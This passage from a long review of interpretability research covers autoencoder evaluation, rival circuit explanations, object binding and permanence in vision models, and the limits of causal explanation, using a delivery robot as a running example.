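When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. But TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but important feature, such as one for a child hidden behind a van. Since TopK did so much better, the fault lies as much with particular designs as with the general idea.

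Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so researchers score autoencoders indirectly. They test how well a short description predicts when a feature will be active and how well a single feature identifies a topic. They also test whether changing features can edit one fact without altering others, for instance by making a language model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with deliberately weakened versions. In the mildest version, the feature directions started at random and had to stay close to their starting points. This version scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on topics, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing.

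These figures are less damaging to autoencoders than they seem. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could still turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given target, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.6. The restricted version could therefore still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in one design the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself, and that seems right. The usual scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, but this doesn't mean the features are arbitrary.

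### Circuits and rival explanations of one model

Circuit analysis uses interventions from the start. Researchers disable components, keep the ones that affect a behaviour, and check that the remaining subnetwork, called the circuit, still reproduces it. Then they work out what each part of the circuit does. They can also start with a proposed algorithm and search the network for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps.

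In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether either procedure leads to a single answer. They trained networks small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and even within a single subnetwork, logic gates could be assigned to the neurons in several consistent ways.

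Starting from an algorithm gave no better result. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, or only the second. To test whether a network uses a given algorithm, researchers take the value of an intermediate step from one input and insert it while the algorithm processes another input. They make the matching change in the network and see whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network, and each passed perfectly in several different places.

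The XOR network is more troubling than the robot example, because several explanations of that one model all pass the field's own tests. In the robot example, A and B are separate models, and each has one correct explanation.

Some of the conflict may be only apparent. If a network contains two pathways that can each do the job, a circuit built from either one will pass a test of sufficiency, but neither will be the whole mechanism. Large networks do have such redundancy. In what researchers call the hydra effect, other components compensate when one that seemed important is disabled.

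Redundancy does not as easily explain how two algorithms with different intermediate steps could both be correct. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so few interventions could distinguish the candidates. A larger task would allow more such interventions, while a larger network would have more places to find a spurious match. We can't determine from experiments on toy networks which effect is stronger.

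### Stricter tests

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance, and so identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability research produces similar false findings and should adopt statisticians' remedies.

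Their simplest proposal is a null test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with the same architecture but random weights. They then compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that the result is unlikely to come from the architecture and the method alone.

One test compared probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 20 copies of it with random weights, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model detected whether a review was favourable far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Even a random network turns "superb" and "dreadful" into different activations, and the probe can learn which activations go with favourable reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead,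 those on the middle layers of the trained model did better than those on the random copies. A third test probed another language model, Pythia-160m, for where places are in the world. Its representations of single words already held some of this information, and its final layers added to it.

With 20 copies, p can never be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random copy that matches the trained network raises it to about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for film reviews is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and BERT's later layers did show a growing advantage over the random copies. The null test is still worth running because some findings failed it and others passed, though Méloux and colleagues themselves call it a very low bar.

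They also want researchers to state in advance which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. If several tie, the researchers should report the tie as uncertainty. For model A, "it uses the light" and "it uses the beep" tie as long as the questions concern only crossings like those in the footage, but adding the question "what if the beeper fails?" breaks the tie.

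Under this approach, researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the system, and no longer hope to find one true explanation of a network for all purposes. By that standard, competing explanations of the XOR network are harmless if they give the same answer to every question people need to ask. If they predict different results for some intervention, the next experiment is to test that intervention.

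In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) defend the study of internals on different grounds. They think researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by combining many kinds of evidence and ruling out rival hypotheses. A single tool can mislead, much as a recording of the brain's electrical activity won't reveal its anatomy.

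Chris Olah and colleagues' main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classification network. They first generated pictures that strongly activated particular neurons, and traced the connections back towards the input to see what fed them. The neurons might have been responding to a few familiar curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. They concluded that the network combines simple edge detectors into line and early curve detectors, then combines those into full curve detectors. One of them then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following this account. The handmade circuit responded very much like the original, which has over 50,000 parameters.

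Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Similar responses would be weaker evidence on their own, since the XOR experiments show that different algorithms can produce the same outputs. They are much more persuasive here because the team had also read the structure from the weights and excluded an obvious rival explanation. But the team explained only one circuit in the first five layers, while Kästner and Crook hope for explanations of whole systems.

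Studying a model's neurons can be worth the effort because it can explain the model's mistakes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A heat map could show that the label mattered but not why. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and predicts that other labels would cause the same kind of mistake.

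### What a simpler explanation must lose

One objection applies however well researchers test their explanations. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats both the model and its explanation as functions that turn inputs into outputs. He measures the complexity of a function g by K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. His complexity gap theorem states that, for a model f and some constant c,

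if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then f would be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input, which may be unimportant. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post on Rao's work, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation could match the model on every scan a clinic takes and fail only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce. That match is no longer assured once the inputs change, perhaps because the clinic buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

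K also depends on what a network computes, not on how many weights it has. The network that learned modular addition may have thousands of weights, but if it always answers correctly, one line of code can produce the same outputs. Under the theorem, that line can be a perfect explanation in Rao's sense, but not in the sense of mechanistic interpretability, because it leaves out the network's wave-based method. Rao's result limits simple stand-ins for a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a true account of one decision or one circuit.

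A model built to be explainable has an explanation that is both simple and fully accurate only if the model itself is simple. Rao proves that a function of complexity C has a perfect explanation of complexity C, namely the function itself. A short list of rules can therefore serve as its own explanation, but such a list can compute only a limited range of functions. In a concept bottleneck model, the last step, from concepts to prediction, can be simple enough to read exactly. The step from pixels to a concept such as "child behind van" is usually a large network, and any much simpler account of that step must be wrong somewhere. Guide Labs likewise promises answers to certain questions about its model's outputs, but does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

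### Faults of the tools and limits on any tool

Researchers could correct many of these failures without changing how the model is trained. They can first run a saliency method or a probe on random networks, follow a probe with an intervention, and retrain an autoencoder with several seeds to see which features recur. They can replace an artificial blank with a natural scene without the object. When several circuits pass, they can report all of them and look for an experiment that distinguishes between them.

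Rao's theorem would apply even to a perfect explanation tool, and equally good training runs can still produce models with different reasons for their outputs. Both points also apply to models designed to be readable, so neither is an argument for building explainability in.

A method applied after training can't change the network it explains. It can show that the network has merged the light and the beep into one variable, but it can't separate them. It also can't give the network a sensible response to a missing input, or remove the spare pathways that let several circuits pass the same test. Developers can do these things by changing the data, the architecture or the objective. Whether they need to depends on how often ordinary training produces variables distinct enough to read, and the answer may differ for objects, causes and goals.

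## Do trained networks keep track of individual objects?

To explain why it stopped, the delivery robot would have to refer to one particular child. Its network must first group a face, a coat and two legs into one object, a step cognitive scientists call binding. It must also tell that object apart from another that looks the same. Once the child is behind the van, the network must still treat her as the same child who was on the pavement.

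People keep track of individual objects easily, even though the brain processes features such as colour, shape and motion in different areas and has to work out which features belong to which object. Researchers call this the binding problem. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi et al., 2025) cites Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but can no longer bind them.

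### What a heat map cannot express

Identity is a relation between two observations, and a heat map's list of pixel scores has no place for it.

Suppose two children in the same school uniform walk behind the van and one comes out at the other end. The robot's network might match her with the first child or the second. A heat map of the latest frame can show that she matters to the decision, but not which of the two the network matched her with. If both children stay hidden, the frame has no pixels of them to score, so the map can only highlight the van.

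A map over the whole clip does a little better because it can highlight earlier frames where the children were visible. But it would highlight those frames whether or not the network kept a record of the children once they were hidden.

Heat maps have this limit, but some other methods applied after training do not. A probe, for example, can take two patches of a picture as input and test whether the network represents them as parts of the same object. It helps to look first at networks whose designers gave them a place to store each object.

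### Slots that compete for the picture

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) gave a network K vectors called slots, s₁ … s_K, and made the slots divide the picture between them. An ordinary vision network first turns the picture into N feature vectors x₁ … x_N, each describing one region. The slots start as random draws from the same distribution. If they started out identical, they would receive identical updates and stay identical.

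Each round begins by measuring how well every region matches every slot:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Here k and q are learned transformations that bring regions and slots to a common size D. The scores then become shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each region add up to 1, and one slot can gain a region only at the expense of the others. If a patch of the child's coat scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot, the first gets 88% of the patch and the second 12%. Each slot then takes a weighted average of what it has won,

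uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ), with Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ

where v is a third learned transformation and the sum in W runs over the regions. Finally, a small recurrent network combines the slot's old contents with this average:

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

A slot that holds part of the coat after one round matches the rest of the coat better in the next. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

The network is trained without object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial picture and a mask, the masks determine how the partial pictures combine into a full image, and training minimises the squared difference between that image and the original. Because each slot can hold only a limited amount of information, the error is lower when each one represents a coherent piece of the scene.

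Slot attention works very well on computer-drawn scenes. The researchers compared the slots' masks with the true outlines of the objects, using a score that is 0% for random groupings and 100% for perfect ones. Slot attention scored 98.8% on scenes with up to six simple solids, and 91.3% on flat coloured shapes that may overlap. It scored 99.5% on Tetris-like blocks, excluding one of five training runs, in which the slots had cut the picture into stripes. When the flat shapes were all white on a black background, the score was only 69.4%, so the method relies partly on colour to tell objects apart and may also struggle with two children in the same uniform.

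Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, and later work had to change it for real images. According to *QASA* (2026), DINOSAUR scaled slots to real images by reconstructing the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. Slot methods for real images therefore rely partly on a network not designed around objects. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025), Tian, Yang and colleagues still found that existing slot models were too sensitive to low-level features and captured too little information about what things are.

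The original method also handles only still pictures. Its slots are interchangeable, so the slot that holds the child in one frame may not hold her in the next. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes successors for video, including SAVi, which learns consistency over time by predicting how parts of the picture move. But a method that keeps each visible object in the same slot may still have no slot for an object that is hidden.

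### Carrying a hidden object forward

Loci-Looped, a model by Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, was built for hidden objects. Each slot k holds one code for what an object looks like and another for where it is. At every frame the model has two versions of each code, one computed from the camera picture and one predicted from the previous frame. A gate mixes them:

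Gₖ = αₖ G̃ₖ + (1 − αₖ) Ĝₖ

G̃ₖ is the observed appearance, Ĝₖ is the predicted appearance, and αₖ is how far the gate is open. The position code has its own gate, which works the same way. A small network sets α from the observation, the prediction and the last position, and α can reach exactly 0. The slot then uses no camera input and runs only on its own predictions. Traub and colleagues call this imagination.

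Training penalises every opening of the gate, so the model relied on prediction for 91% of the mix even when objects were visible. This constantly trained it to predict without visual input. When objects were hidden, prediction made up 99% of the mix.

The main test used 35 synthetic videos in which one or two objects pass behind a screen and come out on the other side. Of the slots that had picked up an object before it disappeared, 96.6% were still within 10% of its true position when it left the scene, compared with 3.2% for SAVi. The gate accounted for most of the improvement, since a version trained without the inner loop scored 7.4%. A version whose gate opened in proportion to how much of the object was visible scored 43.6%.

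The model also produced larger prediction errors when a hidden object failed to reappear. The difference was barely significant when the object should have emerged (p = 0.047), but clear once the screen fell over and showed nothing behind it. Between those two moments, the model tended to place the missing object behind the screen.

Becker, Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Object Permanence from Videos*, base the design on a theory that infants keep temporary files on what each object is and where it is, and use physical knowledge to predict what the objects will do. The design is attractive for explanation because the file is part of the computation. An engineer could look up the slot for the hidden child, decode her full shape and position, and change them to see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

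But the objects in these videos moved at constant speed in a constant direction and never collided, so continuing a hidden object's path gave a good guess of where it was. Traub and colleagues leave to future work cases in which something acts while hidden, such as a child stopping or turning round behind a van. They also gave the model a picture of the empty background, and they describe their datasets as very simple. Their project page shows the model tracking cars through occlusions in real video but gives no scores.

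### Binding that nobody designed

Most vision networks have no slots. A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of patches, and each layer lets the patches exchange information. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether such networks nevertheless represent which patches belong together. They trained a probe on pairs of patches from real photographs:

p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here x and y are the activations of the two patches, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b. Because the formula multiplies the two sets of activations, it can detect a relation between the patches that can't be found in either set alone.

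Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6% of pairs. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, a network trained on unlabelled images. It reached 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on a network trained to reconstruct hidden pixels. All these networks are vision transformers, so the differences must come from how developers trained them, not from the architecture alone.

A probe could do fairly well by recognising kinds of object, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair must belong to different objects. To check this, Li and colleagues built a picture with two identical red cars, a similar car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly distinguished individual cars, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. Information about each patch's position also faded in the later layers. They suggest that the network uses position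 to tell similar objects apart and then discards it. If so, this way of telling objects apart depends heavily on position and would not help the network recognise the same car after it has moved.

Besides decoding the network's activations, the researchers altered them. When they took the part that carried the binding signal and shuffled it among the patches, the overlap between the network's outlines of individual objects and the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Giving each patch the average binding signal of its true object raised the overlap to 37.0%.

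This is some evidence that the network uses the signal, but it isn't conclusive. The team had to retrain the part that draws the outlines, and shuffling may have scrambled other information, such as position. The paper's claim that the signal guides attention is based on modest correlations of 0.16 and 0.20. Li and colleagues write that they have not established a causal link between binding and task performance.

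Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to find out what the signal contains. He held the size of the object roughly constant and varied the distance d between two patches of it. The probability that the probe linked them followed

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where λ is the distance over which the link weakens and c is a floor that remains at any distance. For DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, it fell from 0.69 for neighbouring patches to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. A child close to the camera, who matters most to the robot, fills the most patches.

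The probe also confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. A simple measure of how alike the patches were gave a gap about half as large, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the confusion. Singal concludes that the signal mixes local coherence with weaker information about an object's class. All his evidence comes from decoding, and he didn't test the signal by intervening on the network. The probe also classifies each pair of patches separately, so it could miss a large object that the network holds together through a chain of links between neighbouring patches.

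### Who lives where

A language model that reads "Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Lima" also has to bind each city to the right person. Li and colleagues describe studies by Feng and Steinhardt (2023) and by Dai and others (2024), which found that language models link a person and an attribute by adding the same code, called a binding ID, to the activations of both.

These researchers also edited the code to swap or redirect the relations, so that the model tre 
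ats Alice as the one who lives in Lima. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the code than the shuffling experiment, because the edit produces a specific, predictable change, while shuffling produces a general decline. However, two codes that lie close together are hard to tell apart.

Binding IDs show that ordinary training can produce a working mechanism for telling individuals apart. But a language model can access the sentence about Alice for as long as it remains in the input, whereas the robot's camera can't see the child once the child is out of sight. Evidence that networks keep track of objects they can no longer see has to come from video.

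### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test infants by showing them possible and impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring whether they look longer at the impossible ones. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta that predicts its own representation of missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. The paper measured the network's "surprise" as the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from the actual next frames. A model passes if this distance is larger for the impossible video in a pair than for the possible one.

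V-JEPA, a model trained on video, picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. On the IntPhys pairs that test object permanence, the principle that objects continue to exist when hidden, smaller versions of the model scored 86%, compared with 51% for untrained networks. Training on just 128 hours of video was enough for results above chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without hardwired knowledge of objects.

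The figures favor the models because each one uses the context length that worked best for that model and property. The models also did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions. More importantly for explanation, a higher error on the impossible video does not show what caused the error. The team neither decoded a record of the hidden object nor intervened on one.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) made the test harder by replacing the original's very basic scenes with photorealistic ones, some filmed with a moving camera. When the camera moves, a stationary object moves across the screen, so storing its last screen position is no longer enough. But the benchmark still compares errors on possible and impossible videos, which doesn't show what the model retains while the object is hidden.

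### What remains of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested this directly on V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. The network has an encoder, which turns the video it receives into representations, and a predictor, which fills in representations for the parts withheld from the encoder. Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of scenes that were the same except inside a hidden strip, where a moving ball either continued or vanished. They then checked which version the predictor's output resembled more:

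e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

Here ẑ is the prediction for the hidden strip, and z_present and z_absent are the encoder's representations of the two versions when the strip is visible. If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the version that contains the ball.

In the main test of the middle-sized of three models, the prediction was closer to "present" in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared. About a quarter of a second later, that share had fallen to 0%. The other two models also lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. Results were better with a stationary ball, but even the middle-sized model kept it in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last view would have kept it in at least 97%.

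"Lost" is slightly too strong, because a small shift in e, from +0.014 to −0.030, flipped the decision, and a trace of the moving ball remained. The test also left far more of the scene visible than training had. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in training, the middle-sized model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it almost at once.

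A probe on the encoder's activations detected the ball without error. When a ball went into a box and the box closed, a probe could still read the contents with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The same probe was then applied to the output of the predictor, the part of the network that predicts what happens next. It found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The predictor made almost no use of the encoder's information about the ball.

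Xie and Alanwar fixed this by training the predictor for only 3,000 more steps, with the encoder unchanged, on artificial scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball would still be there rose from 5% to 100%, and it didn't predict a ball in matched scenes where none had gone in. Its score on the original IntPhys benchmark rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But training on scenes without containers also raised the score, so a good score on IntPhys is poor evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects. That weakens Garrido and colleagues' conclusion about object permanence in the earlier model, although Xie and Alanwar didn't run this exact test on that model.

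Training data also affects what a model learns. After further training on natural videos with parts hidden from some moment onwards, the predictor kept a moving ball in its predictions for longer, but mostly predicted that the ball had stopped where it was last seen. A robot that made this error would predict that the child was still at the rear of the van while she walked on to the front.

These tests hide a single ball, so they show whether the model keeps something in place, but not whether it tracks which object it is. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that requires tracking which object is which. Two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again, and a video generator has to continue the clip with each object in its original box.

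They trained a model on 1.5 million clips from this and 149 other tasks about hidden and solid objects. In blind comparisons by 20 people, it came first among four models that continue a given video, and third among 14 models overall. The ranking is relative and covers all the tasks together, so we can't tell from it how often any model got the swapped boxes right. The raters also didn't examine how a model produced its answer.

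### Agents and children

Unlike a video predictor, an agent must act on what it can no longer see. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared children with two kinds of agent that learn by trial and error. One used PPO, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly from rewards. The other, DreamerV3, also learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The tests included three tasks about hidden objects and a range of control tasks, which help distinguish failures of object permanence from other problems, such as poor steering.

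The children did well on every task. The agents' results were mixed, and the pattern across tasks did not suggest robust object permanence in either agent. DreamerV3's failure matters for the argument about design because the agent has an explicit world model, and having one doesn't ensure that it keeps track of individual objects. However, the comparison looked only at behaviour, so the agents may have represented the hidden objects but failed to act on them, as V-JEPA 2's predictor failed to use information in its encoder.

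The 2026 studies test video models, not agents, so they don't overturn this result. But they make it look less like a permanent limit of trained networks, because a short period of the right training gave V-JEPA 2's predictor one of the abilities it lacked.

### A fault in the model or in the tools?

V-JEPA 2's main fault with hidden objects is in the model itself, and locating it required tools applied after training. The predictor's output barely represented the hidden ball, so a better tool could not have recovered it. This supports the critics' view that the system itself sometimes has to change. But the change that worked was training one part of the network on different scenes, without adding slots or any other explicit record of objects.

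The same case shows how an engineer could misjudge the robot. If its brakes depended on a predictor like V-JEPA 2's, a probe on the encoder would detect the hidden child even though the predictor no longer tracked her. The engineer would need to test the predictor, because the brakes depend on its output.

If slots worked on a busy street, she would at least know where to look. The binding experiments suggest that an ordinary network may already hold much of the information she needs about visible objects. The two children in the same uniform remain the hardest case for both approaches. Slots separate objects less well without colour, the binding signal in ordinary networks shifts towards marking an object's class rather than the individual object, and the clearest tests of hidden objects have so far used only one ball.

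## Can an explanation added after training state causes?

When a delivery robot stops near a child, engineers can test whether she caused it to stop by replaying the scene without her, but the replay can't show what would have happened to her if the robot had driven on. An explanation tool added after training therefore has a good chance of being right about what causes the network's behavior. Whether it can support causal claims about events in the street depends partly on what anyone could learn about causes from the training data.

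### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" sorts questions into three rungs. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Intervention concerns what happens if someone sets a variable to a chosen value. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different.

A structural causal model can answer all three. It is a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes, together with the probabilities of whatever the equations leave unexplained. Suppose the robot's route passes a school. Z is 1 if school has just finished, X is 1 if the lamp over the gate is lit, and Y is 1 if there are children in the road. A slightly unreliable timer controls the lamp, and the children are slightly unreliable too:

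Z = 0 or 1, with equal chance

X = Z with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 − Z

Y = Z with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 − Z

The errors in X and Y are independent. X does not appear in the equation for Y, so the lamp has no effect on the children. But a lit lamp does tell an observer that school has probably finished:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

To work out an intervention, we replace the equation for X with X = 1, as if an engineer had switched the lamp on, and leave the other equations alone. The lamp then carries no information about the time:

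P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose that one afternoon the lamp is lit and there are children in the road, and we ask whether the children would have been there if school had not just finished. First, we infer what probably happened. Either school had finished and X and Y both copied Z correctly, or it had not and both copied Z wrongly. The odds are 0.81 to 0.01 in favor of the first case, so its probability is 98.8%. Second, we set Z to 0 and keep that afternoon's errors as they were. Third, we recompute Y and find that the road would have been empty with probability 98.8%. If someone sets Z to 0 on an arbitrary afternoon, the probability of an empty road is only 90%, because we know nothing about that day's errors.

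Counterfactuals also depend on details that no experiment can reveal, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon. Suppose the children follow the timetable on 80% of days, are in the road regardless on 10%, and stay away regardless on 10%. Every observation and intervention has the same probabilities as before, but the counterfactual answer falls from 98.8% to 87.8%.

### A correct score for the wrong question

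Now suppose that a network sees only the lamp and learns to predict whether there are children in the road. With enough data, its output will be 0.82 when the lamp is lit and 0.18 when it is dark, or 0.5 on average. With a single input, the Shapley value of the lit lamp is simply the difference from that average:

0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32

This is true of the predictor, because its output rises to 0.82 if an engineer sets its input to 1. But it is false as a claim about the street, where lighting the lamp does not make children more likely to be present. The network gives the best possible guess for someone who sees the lamp, and the tool correctly reports how the network makes that guess. Even so, a council could not keep children out of the road by removing the lamp.

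People often want an explanation so that they can act on it. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) gives the example of a bank's model that would have approved a loan if the applicant had been better educated. Getting a degree also makes her older and probably changes her salary, so when she reapplies she will no longer match the applicant described in the explanation, and the model may refuse her again.

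### Causes inside the model

A network's computation is a structural causal model. Each activation is a variable, the weights determine its equation, and the input plays the role of the factors the model leaves unexplained. Researchers with access to the network can set any variable and compute the rest. Karimi therefore describes mechanistic interpretability as exact causal discovery, but adds that a person can't follow billions of variables without grouping them into larger ones.

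Researchers who can make any intervention may still choose the wrong one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to claims about language models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, this is evidence only of association, because an earlier layer might be causing both the activations and the refusals. If researchers replace those activations and the model refuses more often, they have evidence of the intervention's effect on the prompts they tested. They haven't shown that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will work against new attempts to get round it.

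The counterfactual question is about one prompt: if a user has tricked the model into complying, which change to its activations would have made it refuse? Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about the raw activations, because a run of a network can be repeated exactly, with the same prompt and random numbers, and only one activation changed. It is still difficult to say what the change means, since an edit that produces a refusal may have altered the model's estimate of harm, its interpretation of the topic, or several things at once.

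This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence singles out one answer. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of examples that differ in some respects. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary between the paired examples. But if tone and topic always change together, it cannot separate them. In a network, researchers can usually supply the missing evidence by constructing examples in which only the tone changes. Several circuits may still pass the same test, but researchers can always run another experiment to try to tell them apart.

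### What the data leave open

Experiments on the world are often impossible, expensive or unethical, so most training data consist of things people happened to record. If we had unlimited records of the lamp and the children but no record of the time, at least three causal explanations would fit the data perfectly.

| Causal story | Chance of children, given that the lamp is lit | Chance of children if someone lights the lamp | Chance that the lamp is lit if someone puts children in the road |
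|---|---|---|---|
| The end of school affects both | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The lamp affects the children | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| The children affect the lamp | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Recording the time helps less than one might expect. The lamp could be the signal for the end of school, which then brings out the children. That chain fits the full records of all three variables just as well as the true story, and it implies that lighting the lamp raises the chance of children to 0.82. We reject it because we know that a lamp on a timer doesn't end the school day. Once we assume that Z affects X and that nothing else connects X with Y, the same records are enough to compute the effect of the lamp:

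P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) P(Z=z) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Elias Bareinboim and others set out the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022. It shows that, for almost every causal system, even perfect knowledge of all the associations leaves some questions about interventions unanswered. Perfect knowledge of all the interventions likewise leaves some counterfactual questions open, as the two versions of the children's behaviour showed. Records can still help answer causal questions, but the answer must come partly from assumptions or experiments.

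This limit applies to explicit causal models as much as to ordinary networks. A designer can give the robot a component that stores arrows between causes and effects, but records from ordinary afternoons won't determine which way the arrows point. She can draw them herself, probably correctly if she knows how the street works, but then the causal knowledge comes from her rather than from the records.

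### Does an explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi argues that explainability researchers disagree because they have not looked for the right standard, which he takes to be the true causal model of the system in question. He divides the field's work into six questions, two each about data, models and decisions, and matches the three pairs to the three rungs of the ladder of causation. The questions about data are what explains their distribution and which factors generated them. The questions about a model are how it turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The questions about a decision are why it came out as it did and why it would have differed for another input.

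His sufficiency theorem states that the true structural causal model answers all six. The proof shows how to compute each answer, assuming that the equations contain no loops and that no common cause has gone unmeasured. This is hard to dispute. His necessity theorem states that a model that differs from the true one in a single equation, or in the probabilities of the unexplained factors, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. The reasoning comes down to three steps:

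1. By definition, an answer is accurate and complete only if it is exactly the answer that the true causal model gives.
2. By assumption, any two different causal models under consideration disagree on at least one of the six questions.
3. So a model that differs from the true one disagrees with it somewhere, and is wrong there by definition.

Necessity therefore follows almost entirely from the definition and the assumption. Karimi denies that this makes it a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor theoretically possible, which researchers use as a standard although they almost never have it. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it gives no reason to think that someone with one question needs the whole model. The council only needs to know whether the lamp affects the children's habits, and both accounts of those habits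 imply that it doesn't, even though at most one of them can be true.

The proof is also weaker for questions about the AI model than for questions about the world. According to the proof, without causal information we could only estimate how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, and a hidden common cause could mislead us. This would be true of someone who only watched the model in use, but an engineer who has the network can choose its inputs, and its weights already give her the exact equations of the computation. The need for causal information therefore doesn't prevent her from explaining the network itself after training, though the difficulty of making the equations readable may.

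Karimi's practical advice is less demanding than the theorem. He accepts that explanations based on associations may be enough for spotting biases or anomalies, and recommends approximate causal models where people need to act. He also admits that he is replacing one hard problem with another, since the data needed to discover a causal structure can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Some critics doubt that structural equations suit human explanation at all, because people reason about objects and forces. For example, the question "What if there had been no van?" is awkward to express in a model whose fixed list of variables doesn't include the van.

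### Accurate models and faithful explanations

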